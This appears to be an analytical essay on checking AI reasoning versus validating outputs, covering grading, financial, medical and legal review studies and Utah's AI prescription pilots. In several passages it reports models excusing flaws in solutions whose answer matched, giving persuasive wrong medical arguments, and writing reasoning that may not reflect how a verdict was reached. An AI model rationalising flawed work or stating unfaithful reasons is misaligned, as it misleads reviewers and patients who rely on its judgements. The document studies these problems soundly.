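Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an "answer confirmation bias", in which a model works out the answer, finds that it matches the one given, and then excuses faults in the steps. Some of the models' written reasoning fits this description. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he cycled between the stops. The solution being graded subtracted 20 from 60 to get 40 and then gave 25 miles, without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning noted the omission, but the model gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction "internally".

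A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the internal activity of some open models whether a solution was sound. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B was right about 89% of the time on new solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted as sound.

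They take this to mean that a valid answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. But in the probe's training examples, the model's verdict always matched the truth, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead. It would then fail on the solutions that fooled the model. A second probe, trained on all three kinds of case, still did little better than chance on those solutions. Whatever the cause, the difference between flawed and sound reasoning was hard to detect in the model's activity.

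In the third experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving every step unchanged. The models reversed their verdict in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Replacing only the models' internal activity at the position of the answer reversed the verdict in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases.

This shows that the answer influences the verdict, but not that a right answer had hidden the original flaw, because changing the answer introduces a new flaw. If the steps lead to 19 and the last line reads 20, even a careful grader who never noticed that the steps were in the wrong order should reject the solution. A better test would remove the final answer, or count a rejection only if the model named the planted flaw.

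Writing style is a less likely explanation. A model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so graders might have recognised its style. But when the researchers produced 240 new solutions with wrong answers that imitated the original solutions, five models still caught 89% to 99.6% of them.

### How serious are the flaws?

A scrambled solution can contain every necessary step and no false statement. One such solution in the study calculates how many hours of a television show someone watched on Friday before giving the hours for Monday to Wednesday. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but awarded full marks. A lawyer who states the conclusion before the reasons uses a similar order, which judges prefer. GPT-5.4 broke its instructions, which included a scrambled solution as an example of work that deserved one mark out of three. But its mistake was in applying the marking scheme, and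 it may have understood the mathematics.

Missing steps raise a different problem, because every argument leaves something out. Whether 40 − 15 is too obvious to write down depends on the reader. The people in the study were close to chance on missing steps, and none of the worked examples they saw covered them. This suggests the boundary between a missing step and an acceptable omission was unclear, though people may also fill gaps without noticing, as the models seem to.

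Scrambled and incomplete solutions account for 487 of the 1,001 items, and the models missed these two kinds of flaw most often. A grader who caught every circular argument and missing premise but accepted every scrambled or incomplete solution would score 51%, roughly what GPT-5 scored. The models' patterns were not this extreme, but a low overall score can still result largely from accepting scrambled or incomplete solutions.

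The comparison also favours people. They graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. People also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, while the nine models marked down 3% to 10%, so people may have marked down some of the flawed solutions without noticing the planted flaw.

Even so, a model is at fault if it overlooks a missing premise. A solution that uses a class size nobody provided is like a valuation that assumes a required return nobody provided, and a bank would want a reviewer to catch that assumption.

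### Errors in financial, medical and legal texts

Professional documents are longer than school problems and mix facts with reasoning. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. Anyone can spot some of these errors, such as an impossible date. Others require financial knowledge, such as a price-to-earnings ratio mislabelled as a price-to-book ratio. The hardest require reasoning across the document, as when growth is 10.9% in a report's text but 5.7% in a later table.

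They scored reviewers on precision, the share of reported errors that were real, and recall, the share of real errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models were old by late 2026. GPT-4o did best, with an overall F1 of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. But on reasoning errors, GPT-4o found more of them than people did:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
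|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| People | 84.6% | 44.0% | 57.9% |

When people reported a reasoning error, they were usually right, but GPT-4o raised about five false alarms for every two real errors. A bank could use such a model to suggest places to look, if checking an alarm takes a minute, but couldn't let it approve or reject documents on its own. F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed errors, while a bank may care far more about one of them.

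A reviewer who found the right sentence but chose the wrong category of error got no credit. GPT-4o had also written the planted errors and filtered out unsuitable ones, so the test may contain errors that are unusually easy for it to recognise. All the models did worse on longer documents, with F1 falling from about 40% at 2,500 words to 17% at 50,000. Training in finance didn't reliably help. DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1, two small financial models, scored 15.8% and 3.2%, below general models of similar size such as Qwen3-8B.

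*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) covered medicine, law and programming. Its reviewers had to decide whether an argument or a sentence was flawed and describe what was wrong with it. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were among the strongest.

| Material | Sound or flawed? Best model (F1) | Sound or flawed? Experts (F1) | Named the flaw: best model | Named the flaw: experts |
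|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about contract and evidence law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments that misjudge a computer program | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for bad reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |

The last two rows support Sun and colleagues' main finding with different material. Models and programmers were both much worse at identifying a flaw when the argument reached the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they read the failures. The experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some of the difficulty may come from vague or trivial flaws.

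The first three rows look encouraging for model judges, although the best model in each was the best of eight. The legal set has only 40 arguments, written by older models. The medical questions came from MedQA, so a model may have memorized the right answer and used it to reject the wrong ones, which is the shortcut VAIR was built to block.

### Radiologists and three kinds of explanation

A good explanation should help a professional decide when to trust a model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, typing an answer rather than choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little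 or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 80.0% |
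| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically clear gain, with a plausible range of 5 to 19 points. It also outperformed the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the model is wrong.

The last column gives little support to that conclusion. Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Those who saw the ranked list followed them more often, perhaps because a list of five options looks complete and discourages a doctor from thinking of a sixth. The comparison is rough because the figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake on their own, and the wrong diagnoses differed between formats.

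The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of step-by-step output came from the explanation itself, because some of it may have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason in steps, compared with 15 otherwise, and one extra correct case could raise the score of a radiologist who followed the advice by up to five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. When they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They note that this analysis excludes the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

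When the step-by-step output gave a correct diagnosis, radiologists adopted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was incorrect. The faulty explanations didn't harm the diagnosis, and the experiment doesn't show whether the radiologists noticed the faults. But a hospital couldn't treat a radiologist's agreement with the diagnosis as evidence that someone had approved the reasoning.

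### Clinicians and convincing wrong answers

The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* shows how often a professional can accept a detailed argument for the wrong answer. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose 319 exam questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, then asked clinicians to answer each question and evaluate GPT-4's response. GPT-4 usually discussed all five options, so when it was wrong, it argued both for the wrong answer and against the right one. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

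On the 222 questions with a reasonably secure answer, a single clinician recognised only 44% of the flawed responses and accepted 92% of the sound ones. The clinician had plenty of time and access to other sources.

The questions were unusually hard, and no clinicians answered them without seeing GPT-4's response. Some clinicians might have chosen the same wrong answers without it, so the study can't show how many mistakes the arguments caused. The exam was also American and most of the clinicians were British, which may have led to some honest differences over treatment.

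A change partway through the study hints that the arguments did have some effect. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right. The one clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The warning contained no medical information, so if it caused the improvement, this clinician had been giving GPT-4's arguments too much credit. But the researchers did not assign the warning at random, and the later questions may have been easier. The other clinicians, who shared the second review of each question, agreed with GPT-4 about 54% of the time both before and after the warning.

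## When is it enough to validate outputs, and when must reasons be audited?

Auditing a justification takes time, and people and models miss many flaws when they do it, so an organisation needs a good reason to audit. The alternative is to test a system's answers thoroughly and then rely on them without reading the reasons, as medicine has long done.

### The case for tested outputs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without being sure how it works. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 when he argued that medicine should put tested accuracy above explanation. He thinks knowledge of disease is so incomplete that a careful experiment often deserves more trust than the theory behind it.

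Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people developed the disease and died than in the comparison group. An auditor reviewing the reasoning behind either treatment might well have approved it.

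London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque, and that the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. Rejecting an accurate system because nobody can explain it can also mean missing more cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people screened have a disease. A system that detects 95% of cases finds 190 of them, while a more explainable one that detects 90% finds 180. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless the explanations bring a benefit that makes up for the ten additional patients missed.

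Explanations can also do harm. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, criticised the common method of using a simple model to approximate a complex one and explain its outputs. The approximation is never perfect, and changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation. They say this gives users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. Many doctors trust a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because regulators and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to assess how well an AI device performs in the hands of its users, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

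In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the formula behind a model's answers than when they could not. She would use explanations only in audits that look for flaws and bias. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) notes that few studies have tested in advance whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors.

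London would limit each system to specific tasks, test it on varied populations, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep rechecking it. Few products met that standard when Babic and colleagues wrote. Manufacturers had brought most AI devices to the US market by showing that they were equivalent to an existing product, usually without a trial. General-purpose language models fit the comparison with drugs even less well, because users can ask them anything and suppliers keep changing them. London's argument supports relying on a narrow, well-tested tool, but not on a general assistant with a high average exam score.

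### Reasons to look behind the answer

Testing outputs requires correct answers to compare them with. A five-year loan may take years to default, and a client who settles a lawsuit never learns what the court would have awarded. Past loans with known outcomes can stand in for new ones as long as the economy doesn't change too much. For settlement advice, the nearest thing to a correct answer is another lawyer's opinion, and a reader has to examine the argument to judge whether that opinion is any good. The case for auditing reasons is therefore stronger when the correct answer will never be known than when it is only delayed.

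The cases a system handles can also come to differ from those it was tested on. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models but ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. More tests on similar patients would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma.

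London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. This is a good reply if hospitals notice when the decision has changed. Researchers saw the danger here because the ranking conflicted with what doctors know about asthma, which an accuracy score would not have revealed. Ghassemi also worries about changing conditions, such as a pandemic, but she doubts that transparency would alert doctors, and would rather tell them where a model is likely to fail. Given her objection, changing conditions justify auditing reasons only if the auditor finds out what actually produces the model's answers, because a sound argument that the model didn't use is a poor guide to how it will perform on next year's cases.

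People may also deserve reasons for a decision about them even if it was correct, and lenders often have a legal duty to give them. High accuracy can't substitute for those reasons. The best objection comes from Babic and Cohen (2023), who argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* that current explanation methods neither reveal the actual reasons for a decision nor help people plan what to do next. But if they are right, the lender still owes the applicant reasons and needs a different model to provide them. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, where they would accept some loss of accuracy to use a transparent model and make the procedure fair.

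The last argument is that people can correct an error once they have located it. If an auditor finds that the loan system in the first section used last year's earnings, staff can fix that analysis and look for others with the same fault. Babic and colleagues object that an explanation added afterwards may mislead investigators about what went wrong, especially if a product combines several opaque models. This is a serious problem for an engineer repairing the model, but it matters much less to a bank correcting the analysis, because the earnings are from the wrong year whatever happened inside the system.

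*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of this debate in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction is reasonable because a doctor who examines the patient can catch some errors before they affect treatment.

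### Interpretable from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand from the start, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules. The calculation in such a model is also its explanation, so people don't have to choose between an unexplained model and an explanation that may not match how the model works.

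Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on structured data, such as a table of incomes and payment records. Babic and colleagues accept this but expect larger losses on images and genetic sequences. They point out that requiring all models to be interpretable would mean giving up deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models.

Rudin's proposal can't apply directly to a language model, because nobody can follow a calculation through billions of numerical weights, and a scorecard can't be used to read a loan agreement. It can apply to part of the task if the model only supplies the facts and fixed rules determine the conclusion, as in the ratings of clinical trials described earlier.

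A model writes its chain of thought while working towards an answer, so the chain differs from the explanations that Babic and colleagues criticise. It isn't an interpretable model either, although it looks like one. It comes closest to what Rudin wants when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, but even then it may omit something that influenced the answer. On simpler tasks, as Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* warns, written reasoning may be only a learned habit that could disappear.

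### Sound or faithful?

The arguments above require two kinds of audit. An auditor checking soundness needs the documents but not access to the model. An auditor checking faithfulness has to rerun the system on altered cases, usually many times, and may need the supplier's help.

Many professional uses of AI require only that the stated reasons be sound. A judge needs to know whether the authorities in a brief support the argument, not how the lawyer's software found them. A credit committee can approve a valuation if its figures and assumptions are sound. Faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output, matters when readers use those reasons to predict how the system will treat other cases, or when someone has a right to know the actual reasons.

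Soundness and faithfulness also require different amounts of checking. Soundness can vary from one document to the next, so each document needs its own check. Faithfulness depends more on how a system handles a type of task, so an organisation can test it on a sample of cases and repeat the test after each update.

Unfaithful reasoning can also make soundness harder to audit. A model that settles on an answer and then argues for it may leave out contrary evidence. An auditor could miss the omission by reading only the finished argument, so they also have to search the original documents.

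### When an audit pays

An organisation can estimate the costs and benefits of auditing for soundness. Suppose a system writes 1,000 loan analyses, and 5% of them contain an error that matters. An audit catches 60% of these errors but wrongly flags 10% of the good analyses. Each audit costs €20, and a specialist charges €200 to settle each flagged case. For simplicity, assume the specialist is always right.

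The audit catches 30 of the 50 errors. It also flags 95 of the 950 good analyses, so the specialist receives 125 cases, of which 24% contain an error. The audits cost €20,000 and the specialist €25,000, for a total of €45,000, so auditing saves the bank money if a missed error costs more than €1,500 on average.

In general:

break-even cost = (*a* + *s* × flagged share) / (error rate × catch rate)

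Here *a* is the cost of an audit and *s* is the specialist's fee. The flagged share is 12.5%, which gives (20 + 200 × 0.125) / (0.05 × 0.60), or €1,500. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Errors caught | Total cost | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | €45,000 | €1,500 |
| Audit catches 30% of errors | 15 | €42,000 | €2,800 |
| Each audit costs €100 | 30 | €125,000 | €4,167 |
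| Error rate is 1% | 6 | €41,000 | €6,833 |

The last row supports relying on outputs, because the better a system gets, the more an audit costs for each error it catches. But the bank can use this calculation only if it knows the error rate, so it has to validate the outputs before deciding whether to audit the reasons.

A bank doesn't have to audit every loan analysis. Suppose a missed error costs €10,000 on each of 100 large loans and €500 on each of 900 smaller ones. Auditing all 1,000 analyses would prevent an expected €43,500 of losses but would cost €45,000. Auditing only the large loans would prevent an expected €30,000 of losses and cost €4,500.

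The calculation leaves out the benefit of fixing a common cause. If 20 of the 50 errors came from using the wrong year's earnings, and staff corrected the cause, every later batch would have 20 fewer errors. At €1,500 each, that would save €30,000 per batch, even if the bank stopped auditing. But the audit would be worth less if it mostly caught trivial errors and missed the expensive ones.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

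Utah is testing an approach based mainly on outputs. In October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients complete a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and that clinicians handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin.

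Supervision loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

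To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. None of these requirements concerns the system's reasons.

The state also reviews products before they reach patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* includes review by outside clinical experts and a demonstration version that officials can try to break. Nolla says it had tested more than 10,000 cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the pilot is not an endorsement and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The ban on disclaimers gives Nolla a financial reason to find errors that the reviews miss.

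The first stage should catch frequent mistakes. If the true rate at which physicians agree with the system's prescriptions were only 90%, the system would have about a 6% chance of getting agreement on at least 95 out of 100. At a true rate of 93%, the chance would be 29%. The scheme is much less likely to detect rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

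Monthly sampling has a similar limit. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a software update makes 20 of them wrong. The physician has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one, but would see only two on average. If only one prescription a month were wrong, the first would take ten months on average to appear in the sample. Patients can notice some of the errors that sampling misses, because they can see their own skin and have weekly check-ins. Someone whose acne doesn't improve then sees a clinician.

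Other errors could pass every stage. If the questionnaire omits an important question, a physician who relies on the same answers and photographs as the system may approve the same wrong prescription. Physicians who see the system's proposal may also accept it too readily. And if one cream suited 95% of the patients, a program that prescribed it to everyone would meet the agreement target but give the other 5% an unsuitable treatment. An auditor could find that fault sooner by checking whether the system had used each patient's history.

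Acne still suits this approach well. Skin treatments usually carry little risk of harm, the results soon become visible, and a patient can stop using a cream. KSL reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. A mistake with an infection can be more serious and harder for the patient to notice, so a good record with acne would not be enough to justify extending the approach to infections.

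Doctors can disagree about such schemes, as an earlier Utah pilot shows, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class prevents good results with one type of drug from hiding bad results with another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April, which state officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many errors people missed.

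### Credit, litigation and diagnosis

Validating outputs is most likely to be enough when a system repeats a narrow task, the correct answer is soon known, new cases resemble those tested, mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, and nobody is entitled to the reasons. Few professional tasks meet all these conditions.

A personal-loan lender handles thousands of similar applications, so it can learn a lot from testing outputs. But it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Those applicants also have a claim to the actual reasons. Rudin's solution fits here because a scorecard can provide those reasons and may lose little accuracy. If a language model reads the applicants' documents, the lender can check the extracted figures separately.

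A lawyer filing a brief is in almost the opposite position, because each brief is different and many of its arguments have no agreed answer. A tool's good record on earlier briefs therefore can't replace the lawyer's duty to check this one. Auditing the faithfulness of the tool's reasoning would add little, because the argument has to be sound however the tool arrived at it.

For diagnosis, Babic and colleagues give the example of a system that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm from electrocardiograms. This is a narrow task, and cardiologists can check the system's answers against the same recordings. A hospital could reasonably rely on such a system without explanations for its answers if the hospital had tested it on its own patients and equipment and kept monitoring the results. The hospital should be more cautious with a language model that recommends treatment for a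 patient with several illnesses. Few of the tested cases will resemble hers, and the outcome of the treatment may take months to appear, so her doctor needs to check the model's reasoning against her record before treatment begins.
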